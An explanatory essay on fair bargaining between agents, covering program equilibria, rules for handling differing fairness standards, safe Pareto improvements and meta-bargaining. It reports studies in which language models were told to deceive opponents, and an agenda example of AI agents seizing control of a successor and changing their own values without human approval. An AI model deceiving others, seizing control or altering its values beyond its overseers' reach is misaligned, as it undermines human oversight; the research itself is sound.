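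Even with two players, the algorithm gives a larger share to a player who can harm the other. Suppose Anna and Ben would each get 3 without an agreement and could share 10 with one. If neither can hurt the other, the algorithm gives them 5 each. If Anna can destroy Ben's 3 without losing anything herself, his security value falls to 0, and she gets 6.5 while he gets 3.5. Gauthier tried to exclude gains from force when he measured fair shares, but Freaky Fairness includes them from the first step.

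### Greedy programs in equilibrium

Freaky Fairness shows that fair programs can be in equilibrium, but greedy programs can be too. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a type of result first known from repeated games. His theorem shows that any combination of strategies is the outcome of some program equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as they could get when all the others try to minimize their payoff.

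The proof generalises the copy-checking program. The new program contains a role for each player in the chosen outcome and a punishment for each player who might deviate. Each program plays its owner's role if all the programs are identical, but if one player's program is different, the other programs punish that player.

In the demand game, for example, the program could claim 99 when it plays for Anna and 1 when it plays for Ben, but claim the full 100 if the other player's program is different. If both submit this program, Anna gets 99 and Ben gets 1. Ben would get nothing with any other program, so he has no reason to switch. A program that claimed 50 for each of them would work just as well.

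Oesterheld's example in the interview is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 percent of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, the first player gets 0.4 and the second gets 0.8. The first player accepts this because the second player's program would otherwise always cheat, leaving the first with at most 1/3.

Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to outcomes that require the players to take turns or draw lots. In one of their games, each of two players can fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. The obvious fair solution is to toss a coin for the 10, which gives each player 5 on average. But if each program makes its own random choice, they will sometimes both fight or both give way, so the best equal outcome gives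 each player an average of 3.125.

Kalai and colleagues solve this by letting the players draw lots jointly. Each player names a lottery over the outcomes and picks a random number between 0 and 1. If they name the same lottery, the fractional part of the two numbers' sum decides the result, and neither player can influence the odds as long as the other picks at random. If they name different lotteries, both fight. In equilibrium, the players can average 5 each, but they can also average 8 and 2, or any other feasible division that gives each at least 2.

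Proof-based programs have the same limitation. Oesterheld points out that Löb's theorem works whatever the actions are called. If two programs each look for a proof that the other will cheat, and cheat if they find one, both will find one and cheat. By the same reasoning, one program could claim 99 if it can prove that the other claims 1, while the other claims 1 if it can prove that the first claims 99. They would reach agreement as reliably as two programs that looked for proofs of an even split.

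With so many equilibria, the owners need a way to settle on one. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office with a huge stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller choose the same one. They expect the parties to agree on a contract if they can talk first. But the seller will recommend one with a high price, so the talk is likely to turn into the bargaining that the programs were supposed to replace. Kalai and colleagues also suggest that offering only commitments that lead to fair outcomes may be desirable. Somebody would then have to decide which outcomes are fair, and a party that expected to do better without the restriction would have no selfish reason to accept it.

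Oesterheld told Filan that he has "very mixed feelings" about folk theorems because many of the equilibria leave a player with very little, although game theorists often present the theorems as good news.

### When programs see less

Duclaux and colleagues study programs that get only partial information about each other. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population. This gives agents a reason to make themselves readable if they want to avoid waste, but the experiments don't show how they would divide a surplus. Oesterheld thinks less information might help with the division, since it can reduce the number of equilibria. He mentions work in which programs get information only about how similar they are, which in some cases leaves only good equilibria.

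Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs. The models played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma ten times, and before each new game they could read their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some models simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped.

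Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate which types would spread. A population of only the non-deceptive type was stable, and so was one of only deceivers. In a second game, a coin-collecting game on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over. The Prisoner's Dilemma result fits the theory, in which good and bad equilibria coexist. But it is weak evidence about the effects of readable code, because after the first game the programs made much less use of their opponent's code while playing. Many relied on simple reciprocity over the ten rounds, which can support cooperation even between agents that can't read each other.

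### Why the Pareto frontier is not enough

Owners who want to choose a fair equilibrium need a rule for finding it. Shortly before Freaky Fairness, cousin_it proposed one for players who may not be able to pay each other. It gives less weight to a player's utility the more that player's payoff varies along the Pareto frontier, then picks the outcome with the largest weighted total. Anna and Ben's three contracts were worth (0, 10), (8, 6) and (10, 0). Both payoffs range from 0 to 10, so the weights are equal and the rule selects (8, 6), which has the largest total, 14.

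Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, found a flaw in every rule that depends only on the frontier. Suppose Ben discovers that he can get 6.5 by himself, which would leave Anna with 0. Both would do better with a lottery worth 6 to Anna and 7 to Ben, so the new option isn't on the frontier. The rule still gives Ben 6, which is less than he can get alone, so he has no reason to submit a program that follows it. The same problem can arise for any frontier-only rule unless it already gives every player the most they could get. Nash's rule avoids the problem because it measures gains from the disagreement point, and here it would raise Ben's payoff to 8.25.

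Self-interested owners will adopt a rule only if it gives each of them at least what they could get without it. The landowner who gains more by force than from any fair trade won't accept a rule that ignores strength, just as they won't accept Gauthier's argument.

Even owners who both want to be fair may fail to agree. Suppose Anna writes Nash's solution into a copy-checking program and Ben writes Kalai and Smorodinsky's into his. Anna's solution gives (8, 6) and Ben's gives (6.67, 6.67). Because the two texts differ, each program punishes the other. If the punishment is refusing to sign, both owners get nothing, even though either would have accepted the other's proposal to avoid that outcome.

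## Meeting an agent with a different idea of fairness

Neither Anna nor Ben is greedy, but each sees the other's proposal as an attempt to take more than a fair share. If Anna avoided the clash by giving way to anyone who sincerely disagrees with her, greedy agents would have a reason to come to believe, or pretend to believe, that they deserve more.

### Accepting less when the other side gets less too

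Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) proposed a way to compromise without rewarding such beliefs. In his example, two agents who can read each other's code play a Prisoner's Dilemma four times. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The four-round totals are (12, 12) if both always cooperate and (8, 8) if both always cheat.

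Suppose the second agent will cooperate in only three of the four rounds, and only if the first agent cooperates in all of them. The result would be (9, 14). A flexible agent would accept, since 9 is more than 8. Yudkowsky thinks a rational agent should refuse, because anyone who read its code and saw that it would accept (9, 14) would never offer it (12, 12).

Now suppose that the second agent honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair. It is as indignant about (12, 12) as the first agent is about (9, 14). If the first agent accepts (11, 13), the second gets 13 instead of 12 just because it has a different idea of fairness, so everyone who deals with the first agent has a reason to adopt that idea.

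Yudkowsky suggests that the first agent could accept (10, 11) instead. The second agent then gets 11, which is less than the 12 it would have got by agreeing that (12, 12) was fair, so its skewed standard has left it worse off. The first agent gets 10, which is still better than 8. The second agent can accept this outcome too, because by its standard the first agent deserved 11 and got only 10, so the first agent hasn't gained by disagreeing either.

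Under this rule, an agent accepts less than it thinks is fair only if the other side also gets less than the agent thinks is fair for it. The agent can apply the rule by preparing a list of acceptable outcomes, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), with its own payoff first. Each step down the list lowers the other side's payoff, even if it lowers the agent's more. If both agents prepare such lists and neither has a very skewed standard of fairness, they should be able to reach a compromise. If they can't, they don't cooperate.

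To deter an unfair offer, a response must leave the other side worse off even after it uses its other opportunities. Suppose a seller thinks a customer's price is unfairly low and so sells only half as many paperclips at that price. This won't deter the customer if they can buy the other half next door on the same terms.

### Giving each side what the other thinks is fair for it

Stuart Armstrong, another contributor to the forum, replied with a simpler rule. Each agent says which outcome it thinks is fair, and gets the payoff that the *other* thinks is fair for it. If one agent favours (12, 12) and the other (11, 13), the result is (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11).

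In Anna and Ben's case, Ben thinks 6.67 is fair for Anna, and Anna thinks 6 is fair for Ben, so the outcome is (6.67, 6). This is inside the Pareto frontier, because Ben could have had 6.67 without Anna losing anything, but it wastes far less than refusing to sign.

Exaggerating what she deserves neither raises nor lowers Anna's payoff, which depends only on Ben's standard, but it can lower Ben's. If she announced that (10, 0) was fair, she would still get 6.67, and Ben would get 0. One commenter on the post objected that this leaves Ben vulnerable to "pirates", who choose whatever is best for themselves and, when two options are equally good for them, pick the one that is worse for the other side. A pirate still maximises its own payoff, and Armstrong's rule gives it no reason to spare Ben. Anna could also threaten to announce (10, 0) unless Ben changed his standard, and carrying out the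 threat wouldn't reduce her payoff. Armstrong acknowledged that blackmail was possible if the parties went on to negotiate over improvements.

Yudkowsky had a related worry about populations in which a few agents are easy to exploit. Suppose most partners think (12, 12) is fair, but some will agree to give the other side 13. Under Armstrong's rule, an agent that claims 13 gets 13 from the gullible partners and still gets 12 from everyone else, so even one gullible partner makes the skewed claim worthwhile. If ordinary partners respond to the claim by holding the agent to 11, the claim is worthwhile only if more than half of all partners are gullible. This penalty matters because skewed standards leave agents worse off once they spread. Under Armstrong's rule, two agents who each claim 13 and think 11 is fair for the other end up with 11 each instead of 12.

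Another commenter pointed out that Armstrong's rule is Yudkowsky's with a penalty of zero. A larger penalty gives others a stronger reason to adopt the agent's standard, but it wastes more when they sincerely disagree. A small penalty should be enough for pirates, since they need only a slight reason to prefer the outcome that is better for the other side.

### Rejecting unfair offers some of the time

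Yudkowsky's rule needs an outcome that is somewhat bad for both sides, and the ultimatum game doesn't have one. But a responder who accepts or refuses at random can create such an outcome on average. A commenter on the 2013 post suggested accepting (11, 13) with 80 percent probability. The other agent then gets 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 on average, no more than it would have got from (12, 12), and the responder gets 10.4.

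This is probabilistic rejection, which means accepting an unfair offer only with a probability low enough that making it does not pay. Let f be the payoff that the responder thinks is fair for the proposer, x the payoff that the proposer demands, and d the payoff that the proposer gets if they fail to agree. The responder should accept with a probability just under

(f − d)/(x − d).

At exactly this probability, the proposer does equally well with the unfair demand or the fair one. A slightly lower probability gives the proposer a reason to make the fair demand.

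Suppose the parties are dividing 10, get nothing if they disagree, and the responder thinks an equal split is fair:

| Proposer demands | Highest chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | just under 83% | just under 5 | about 3.33 |
| 8 | just under 63% | just under 5 | about 1.25 |
| 9 | just under 56% | just under 5 | about 0.56 |

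A responder who always refused unfair demands would get nothing in the last three rows. This policy and probabilistic rejection both make an equal split the proposer's best choice, but probabilistic rejection saves most of the surplus if the proposer has made an honest mistake about what is fair. The responder also doesn't have to work out whether the mistake was honest.

Sincere disagreement about fairness still wastes some of the surplus. Suppose each side believes it deserves 6 of the 10. The proposer demands 6, but the responder thinks only 4 is fair for the proposer, so it accepts with a probability just under 4/6, or two-thirds. On average, the proposer gets about 4, the responder gets about 2.67, and about a third of the surplus is lost. Armstrong's rule would have given them 4 each and wasted only a fifth.

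The same is true of Anna and Ben. If she proposes (8, 6), he accepts with a probability just under 5/6, because he thinks 6.67 is fair for her. On average, she gets about 6.67 and he gets about 5, which is 1 less than he gets under Armstrong's rule. That loss is a drawback of the method, but the method works when the responder can say only yes or no.

Once a demand has been made, an occasional rejection, like any other refusal, leaves the responder worse off than accepting would. So only a responder that has bound or rewritten itself, or that is updateless, can be relied on to carry out the rejection.

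### Opponents that cannot respond

None of these rules can change the demand of an opponent that can't respond to the agent's policy, such as a negotiator following instructions written years ago. If such an opponent demands 6 of the 10, an agent that refuses one time in six loses about 0.67 on average.

If the agent made an exception for opponents like this and always gave in to them, others would have a reason to make themselves unable to respond. This is a good argument for treating everyone alike when opponents can predict the agent's policy before they decide whether to do this. The argument doesn't apply to an opponent that has already committed to a demand because it expected a different policy.

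Treating everyone alike benefits the agent only if enough opponents can respond to its policy, but probabilistic rejection lowers the share needed. Suppose proposers demand either 5 or 6 out of 10. Those who can respond demand 5 if the agent's policy makes this their best choice, and the rest always demand 6. An agent that accepts everything gets 4 from everyone. An agent that always refuses a demand for 6 does better only if more than 80 percent of proposers can respond. With probabilistic rejection, the share needed falls to about 40 percent, because the agent still gets 3.33 on average from those who can't.

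How often the responder should refuse also depends on how bad disagreement is. If failing to agree leaves both sides at −90 instead of 0, the responder can accept a demand for 6 with a probability just under 95/96. The remaining risk of refusal, just over 1 percent, is enough to make the demand unprofitable. The responder averages about 3 under this policy, compared with −90 if it always refuses.

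But if disagreement leaves the responder at −90 and the proposer at 0, the responder must still refuse one time in six to deter the demand. Against a proposer that can't respond to this policy, it would average about −11.7 instead of the 4 it would get by accepting. Probabilistic rejection therefore loses the responder little when a clash would hurt the proposer badly, but it can be ruinous when a clash would hurt only the responder.

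### When fair agents can always find an outcome

Two agents with different standards of fairness might have no outcome that both find acceptable. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 forum post on "nonexploited bargaining", gives conditions under which this can't happen. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, though the set may include outcomes that exploit others. From the outcomes in everyone's fair set, the players choose one where no player could do better under another of those outcomes without someone else doing worse.

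For this to work, each player must have an acceptable reply to anything the others might do. A player can't, for instance, regard every possible reply to a cheating opponent as leaving it exploited. A player's acceptable replies must also satisfy a continuity condition as the others change what they do, and any mixture of two acceptable replies must be acceptable. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that games have equilibria, then guarantees that the players' fair sets overlap.

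In one example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Each player thinks it should cooperate 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other player 0.8. Each also lowers the payoff it will let the other have by 0.1 for every unit its own falls below 1.1. The best outcome both accept is for each to cooperate about 77 percent of the time and get about 0.77. Armstrong's rule would give them 0.8 each, so the penalty that deters pirates lowers each player's payoff by only about 0.03.

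The theorem doesn't protect a player with an undemanding standard. In another example, one player always cooperates and considers any outcome fair as long as it has cooperated. The other player objects only to getting less than its partner. Both then accept every outcome in which the first player cooperates, even the one where the second always cheats and leaves the first with −1. The procedure doesn't determine which of these outcomes they reach.

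Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" definition of the fair outcome, without supplying one, and asked only how an agent should act on it. In 2022 a contributor to the same forums proposed the ROSE value, a definition meant to give people no reason to make threats. Under the Freaky Fairness algorithm, Anna's share of 10 increased from 5 to 6.5 once she was able to destroy what Ben could get alone. The ROSE value stays the same when players gain the power to destroy each other's payoffs, so Anna and Ben would still get 5 each.

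But the ROSE value has limits. Its inventor's proof that no other solution has the desired properties covers just a simple case, in which one player acts freely and the other can only offer payments. It is also still vulnerable to some conditional threats. Some games have several ROSE values, so the parties may still have to bargain over which one to use.

### Agents trained on different norms

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested what happens when learning agents with different standards of fairness meet. In one of their games, two players repeatedly choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. They get (4, 1) if both choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. A reasonable principle supports each way of coordinating. Bach gives the largest total, Stravinsky gives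 the worse-off player the most, and tossing a coin between them, which gives (3, 1.5) on average, has the largest product of payoffs.

In a second bargaining game, coins appear on a grid. The players can collect some coins only by moving onto them together, and these benefit one player more than the other. Each player can collect other coins alone. Collecting as many coins as possible together gives the largest total benefit, but a norm that also takes equality into account lets the disadvantaged player take some coins alone without being punished.

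For comparison, Stastny and colleagues used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an ordinary coin game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate. They trained agents with two methods. In the first, each agent considers how its behaviour will affect what the other learns. In the second, a form of tit-for-tat, an agent learns to cooperate according to a chosen norm and punish opponents who deviate from it.

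Agents trained separately usually cooperated in the two comparison games. In the bargaining games, they did a little worse than agents trained together, even when they followed the same norm, and much worse when their norms differed. In the coin game with bargaining, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes treated an opponent's attempt to follow another fair norm as cheating and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues then gave some agents a set of norms. If such an agent detected that its opponent was following a different norm, it chose again at random from its own set. It punished only behaviour that a different norm couldn't explain. The table shows how well these agents did in the coin game with bargaining. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 means the outcome was the best possible by at least one of the norms.

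| First player's norm | Second player: largest total | Second player: equality too | Second player: either norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality too | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either norm | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The roles aren't symmetric, so players with different norms failed in one combination (a score of 0.12) but not in the other (0.92). In the failed combination, making the second player flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the first player flexible raised it to 0.91.

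But flexible agents can be exploited. In the concert game, if the first player accepts either norm and the opponent accepts only Stravinsky, they will end up at Stravinsky and the first player will get 2 instead of 4. The opponent has no reason to become flexible. This is the same choice between flexibility and fairness as before, except that the stubborn agent may have a reasonable standard.

Stastny and colleagues also derive a limit on how well agents can do against a different norm without becoming exploitable. Suppose Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule is unexploitable, meaning that when both sides follow it, neither can gain by acting differently. If Anna follows Nash's rule while Ben follows Kalai and Smorodinsky's, she is acting differently, so she can get no more than the 6.67 his rule would have given her. By the same reasoning, Ben can get no more than the 6 her rule would have given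 him. The limit is therefore (6.67, 6), which is what Armstrong's rule gives them.

The agents in these experiments were small networks trained for a single game. Researchers have since experimented with language models that write and read programs, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did. Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, later studied how agents could make a clash less harmful without first settling whose norm is right.

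### Making the clash less harmful

Suppose two countries would go to war over a territory because neither will accept the other's demand. They could instead agree to a lottery that gives each country the same chance of getting the territory as it would have in the war. This would avoid the death and destruction of fighting, and neither country would have to lower its demand or admit that the other's is fair.

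The lottery is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves nobody worse off than their original strategies would have, whatever those strategies were. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. In 2022, Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer published a formal theory of people who delegate a game to representatives. These people can't assign probabilities to how their representatives will play, so they look for new instructions that are at least as good for everyone in every case.

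Oesterheld's original proposal, a surrogate goal, is a way for an agent to modify itself for its own benefit without becoming any fairer. Suppose Ben expects that someone may threaten to burn down his house. He changes his goals so that he cares slightly more about a worthless clay pot than about the house, and gives in to threats against the pot exactly as often as he would have to threats against the house. A blackmailer now does slightly better by threatening the pot. If Ben refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, Ben loses a pot instead of a house, which is much better by his original standard. The blackmailer is no worse off, provided that smashing a pot is no harder than burning a house.

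*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) applies the idea to AI systems that can make binding commitments. In one example, two agents are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half the influence whatever happens. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could keep these demands but agree that, if the demands clash, each will try to seize control without using the device. The fair agent, which demanded half, then concedes nothing, and both agents avoid the worst outcome.

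DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use such improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers might accidentally rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If the system could no longer reach anyone to ask, it could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes how to test current models for commitments and reasoning that could rule out these improvements.

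### How programs could renegotiate

Each party must have a reason to agree to an improvement, even if it would benefit everyone. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, using programs that read each other's code. In their example, two people let programs choose a meeting time from three slots. The first slot gives 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, the second slot reverses these payoffs, and the third gives 1 to each. If the programs choose different slots, the two people don't meet and both get 0.

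Each owner may believe that the other has probably submitted a program that asks for its own favourite slot but gives way to an opponent that always insists. The best reply to such a program is one that always insists. If both owners reason like this, both programs insist, and there is no meeting. Being able to read each other's code doesn't prevent this, because each owner had to choose a program before seeing the other's.

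DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that each owner keep the original program as a default and wrap it in another that can renegotiate. When two such programs meet, they first compute what their defaults would do. If the defaults would clash and both programs propose the same improvement, such as the third slot, they carry it out. Otherwise they do what the defaults would have done. An owner loses nothing by allowing renegotiation, as long as nobody treats the program worse for being able to renegotiate.

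But the owners may want different improvements. One might propose the third slot and the other a coin toss between the first two, which would bring back the original problem. Each program in the paper therefore announces a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on what the other program would accept, and the two programs choose an outcome that is in both sets.

According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, an owner can safely add to the set any outcome that gives the other side no more than it would get from its least favourite outcome on the Pareto frontier. The second player's least favourite is the first slot, which gives it 1. The first player can therefore offer to accept any improvement that gives the second player 1. The second player gains nothing by bargaining harder for such an outcome, since it could have had 1 by giving in completely. If the second player makes the corresponding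 offer, the two sets overlap at (1, 1).

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) summarises the result as a guarantee that each player gets at least as much as in its least preferred trade. Armstrong's rule would also give two parties this minimum if each claimed its favourite outcome. The guarantee can't be strengthened in general, because players with some beliefs about each other would still fail to reach anything better.

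The result rests on several assumptions:

- The programs can read each other's code and check how the other would have responded to different programs.
- The owners know each other's payoffs.
- They choose their programs at the same time and independently.
- Each owner is certain that the other won't respond to a more generous set by accepting fewer of the outcomes that the owner wants.
- An owner who is indifferent between two programs picks the one that accepts more outcomes.

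The fourth assumption is the most doubtful. DiGiovanni acknowledges in the research agenda that the 2024 program is flawed because it makes its fallback offer unconditionally. An opponent can therefore renegotiate more aggressively and still count on the fallback. Making the offer only to opponents who don't do this seems to solve the problem, but DiGiovanni says the formal argument still needs checking.

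Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, relax the assumptions in a different way, using commitments that others can verify only afterwards. They find that even determining whether a safe improvement exists can be computationally hard.

### Why a safety net can encourage greed

A safe Pareto improvement leaves everyone at least as well off if their demands stay the same. But people who expect a clash to do less harm may demand more, just as people with insurance may take more risks.

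Suppose fair agents in the meeting game insist on tossing a coin between the first two slots, which gives each side 2 on average. A greedy agent insists on its favourite slot and gets 3 from flexible partners but nothing from fair ones, so it averages more than 2 only if fewer than a third of its partners are fair. If a clash leads to the third slot instead, the greedy agent gets 1 from fair partners, and it averages more than 2 as long as fewer than half of its partners are fair. This fallback still satisfies Yudkowsky's rule, because the greedy agent gets less than its fair share of 2 from fair partners, but it makes greed less risky.

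DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to take part only if doing so won't lead the other side to demand more. One possible test is whether an agent makes the same demand whether or not its partner takes part. A stricter test is whether it makes the demand it would have made had it known beforehand that its partner wouldn't take part. An agent that always demands 60 percent, but would have demanded 50 percent without the prospect of a safety net, passes the first test and fails the stricter one. Researchers don't yet agree whether the stricter test is necessary.

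The guarantee is most valuable when a clash would be worse than surrender. If failing to agree would leave Anna and Ben at −90 each, the guarantee would raise their payoffs to at least 0, since neither gets less than 0 anywhere on the frontier. But in their original problem they already get 0 if they sign nothing, so the guarantee adds nothing. Armstrong's rule gives them (6.67, 6) only because Anna claims no more than Nash's rule allows her and Ben claims no more than Kalai and Smorodinsky's allows him. If each could call any outcome fair, including the one that gives everything to the agent making the claim, the rule would leave them with (0, 0).

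## Who decides what is fair, and by what fair procedure

Armstrong's rule protects Anna and Ben only if something limits what each of them can call fair. They could agree to allow only certain standards, but they might want different lists, and they would then need a fair way to choose one. *The Bedrock of Fairness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a dialogue about this regress, written five years before Yudkowsky proposed his rule for dealing with people whose standards differ.

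### Three people and a pie

Xannon, Yancy and Zaire are walking separately through a forest when they come upon a pie at the same moment. They all agree to divide it fairly. Yancy takes this to mean a third each. Zaire is hungry and thinks a fair division is half for Zaire and a quarter for each of the others. Xannon also wants thirds, but proposes to settle the disagreement fairly too, by giving all three opinions equal weight. Averaging the three proposals gives Xannon and Yancy 11/36 of the pie each and Zaire 14/36, or about 39 percent.

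Zaire and Yancy both object to averaging. Zaire complains that there are only two theories of fairness, and that averaging counts Xannon's twice just because two people hold it. Yancy complains that Zaire's desires already counted when Yancy allotted everyone an equal third, so averaging counts them again and rewards Zaire for being selfish. The three now disagree about the averaging rule as well as about how to divide the pie.

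Xannon wonders whether the answer might be the limit of an infinite series of fair procedures for choosing fair procedures. The first average gives Zaire 38.9 percent. At the second level, Xannon supports that result, while Yancy still supports thirds and Zaire still wants half, so averaging again gives Zaire 40.7 percent. If Xannon then supports the new result and they average once more, Zaire gets 41.4 percent. If they keep averaging this way, Zaire's share approaches 5/12, or 41.7 percent.

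The regress therefore converges on a division halfway between Yancy's and Zaire's, as if Xannon had never asked for thirds. Xannon loses all influence by accepting each compromise as a new starting point while Yancy and Zaire concede nothing. They still have no reason to accept the result, because neither ever agreed to averaging.

Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If Zaire claims the whole pie while the others keep asking for thirds, Zaire gets 5/9, which is more than the half that Zaire thought fair. The others can defend themselves by exaggerating too. Peiter, a commenter on the dialogue, pointed out that if Xannon and Yancy always claim as much as Zaire does, the average is a third each. Peiter thought this might be an argument for equal shares. But it works only if nobody gets to make the last claim. If Xannon and Yancy have each already claimed half, Zaire can claim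 everything and get exactly half.

### Agreement, equality, or a cover for wanting more

Xannon thinks the point of fairness is to let people agree on a division instead of fighting over it, and that standards of fairness exist only in people's minds, so it makes sense to look for a procedure that everyone accepts. Yancy replies that some possible mind will disagree with any procedure, so the search never ends. People can also agree on a division that is unfair. If everyone had grown up believing that men should get twice as much pie as women, nobody would dispute the unequal split, but Yancy would still call it unfair. Xannon's view seems to imply that such a society would become unfair only when somebody first objected.

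Yancy therefore separates what is fair from what people accept as fair. Equal shares are fair whatever anyone thinks of them, so the regress never starts. This makes a plain rule about dividing pies more attractive than a rule about how to choose rules, and Yudkowsky said in the comments that he wrote the dialogue to bring out that contrast.

But a rule of equal division still needs a definition of who counts. One commenter asked why Zaire shouldn't split into two people, collect a quarter of the pie for each, and merge again with half. A firm could try something similar with subsidiaries. The same commenter asked whether equal shares would still be fair if Zaire's wife had baked the pie, and another asked what would be fair if one of the three had been poisoned and the pie was the antidote. Equal division is most convincing when the claimants don't differ in any way that matters, but people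 can disagree about which differences matter.

Yancy says that fairness is symmetry. Bargaining theory also has a symmetry condition, but it requires equal payoffs only if the problem stays the same when the parties trade places. Anna and Ben's problem doesn't, because the contract worth (8, 6) has no counterpart worth (6, 8). Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule both satisfy the condition and still give different answers. Yancy's rule could settle the dispute only by specifying what Anna and Ben should have equal amounts of, which is what they disagree about.

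Zaire thinks that people talk about fairness to get more pie. If "fair" just means "equal", Zaire argues, Yancy could simply ask for equal shares, and if a committee decides what counts as fair, whoever appoints the committee controls the result. Zaire's position is the closest to that of a purely self-interested agent, and Xannon has the best answer to it. Xannon argues that people probably wouldn't have evolved to appeal to morality if such appeals had no effect. Someone who comes across a murderer and a victim will side with the victim, whose plea can persuade a bystander, unlike the murderer's desire to kill. So even an agent that cares only about its own payoff has a reason to make claims that third parties will support. This explains why appeals to fairness influence people, but it doesn't establish which standard is right, since bystanders may have been brought up to give men twice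 as much pie.

### Voting on it

Paul Gowder, another commenter, pointed out that political philosophers have long debated how far people can resolve such disagreements by agreeing on a procedure, and referred Yudkowsky to the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Waldron starts from the fact that people who disagree about justice still have to act together. He defends majority voting because it gives everyone's opinion equal weight, and because those who lose a vote can accept the result without believing that the majority was right. He also recognises that people disagree about procedures, which they can't resolve by a vote without assuming that voting is the right procedure.

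In the forest, a vote would give Yancy and Xannon their thirds if people vote for what they think is fair. If they vote for what benefits them, then even with equal votes, any two can award themselves half the pie each and leave the third with nothing. The excluded person can then offer one of the two a bigger share to change sides, and this can repeat without end, as in the three-player game that refuted cousin_it's proof.

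Yudkowsky wanted something more definite, because he was trying to work out how to specify the goals of a superintelligent machine. Its designers can tell it to work out what people would decide after ideal reflection, but they must first say what counts as ideal. The order in which people hear arguments, for example, may affect what they conclude. Yudkowsky asked Gowder to suppose that 98 percent of people, after nearly every course their reflection might take, would choose the same order and call it uniquely correct. He asked whether that would make it the rational order and, if Gowder declined to answer, what procedure would settle the question.

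Gowder replied that if no procedure gives a justified answer, people can only go by what their own society accepts at the time. This stops the regress, but Yancy's objection to Xannon applies here too. A society that accepts unequal shares for men and women would build that prejudice into the machine.

### Bargaining over bargaining solutions

Economists have a formal version of Xannon's problem, which they call meta-bargaining. The parties propose bargaining solutions, and a further rule settles the difference. Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, introduced the idea with this procedure:

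1. Each party names a bargaining solution and demands the payoff that this solution gives it.
2. If the demands are incompatible, the parties strike out every outcome that gives either of them more than it demanded.
3. They apply the same two solutions to the outcomes that remain, which produces new demands, and repeat these steps without end.
4. Each party gets the payoff that its demands approach.

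Striking out outcomes seems reasonable because nobody loses anything they asked for. If Anna demands 8, she can hardly object to striking out the outcomes that would have given her more than 8.

Suppose Anna names Nash's rule and Ben names Kalai and Smorodinsky's. With the contracts worth (0, 10), (8, 6) and (10, 0), their demands develop like this:

| Round | Best remaining for Anna | Best remaining for Ben | Anna demands | Ben demands |
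|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.67 | 8 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.25 | 8 | 6.10 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.10 | 8 | 6.04 |

Anna's demand stays at 8 because the outcome (8, 6) always remains available, so by contraction independence Nash's rule keeps selecting it. Ben's rule gives both parties the same fraction of the best they could get. After the first round, Ben's best possible payoff has fallen by a third and Anna's by only a fifth, so his rule now gives him less. His lower demand then removes more of the outcomes that favour him. His demands approach 6, and the result is Nash's outcome, (8, 6).

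The table below gives the result for each pair of rules they could name, with Anna's payoff first.

| | Ben names Nash | Ben names Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Anna names Nash | (8, 6) | (8, 6) |
| Anna names Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6.67, 6) | (6.67, 6.67) |

Anna does better by naming Nash's rule whatever Ben does. Once she has named it, Ben gets 6 with either rule.

*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* extends this to all two-party bargaining problems. The parties may name any solution that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and risk sensitivity, which means that a party never loses when the other becomes more averse to risk. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both qualify. Van Damme proved that Nash's is the only one in this class that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem, meaning that if both parties name it, neither can gain by naming another.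 Other solutions are also equilibria in some problems, such as dividing money that both parties value alike.

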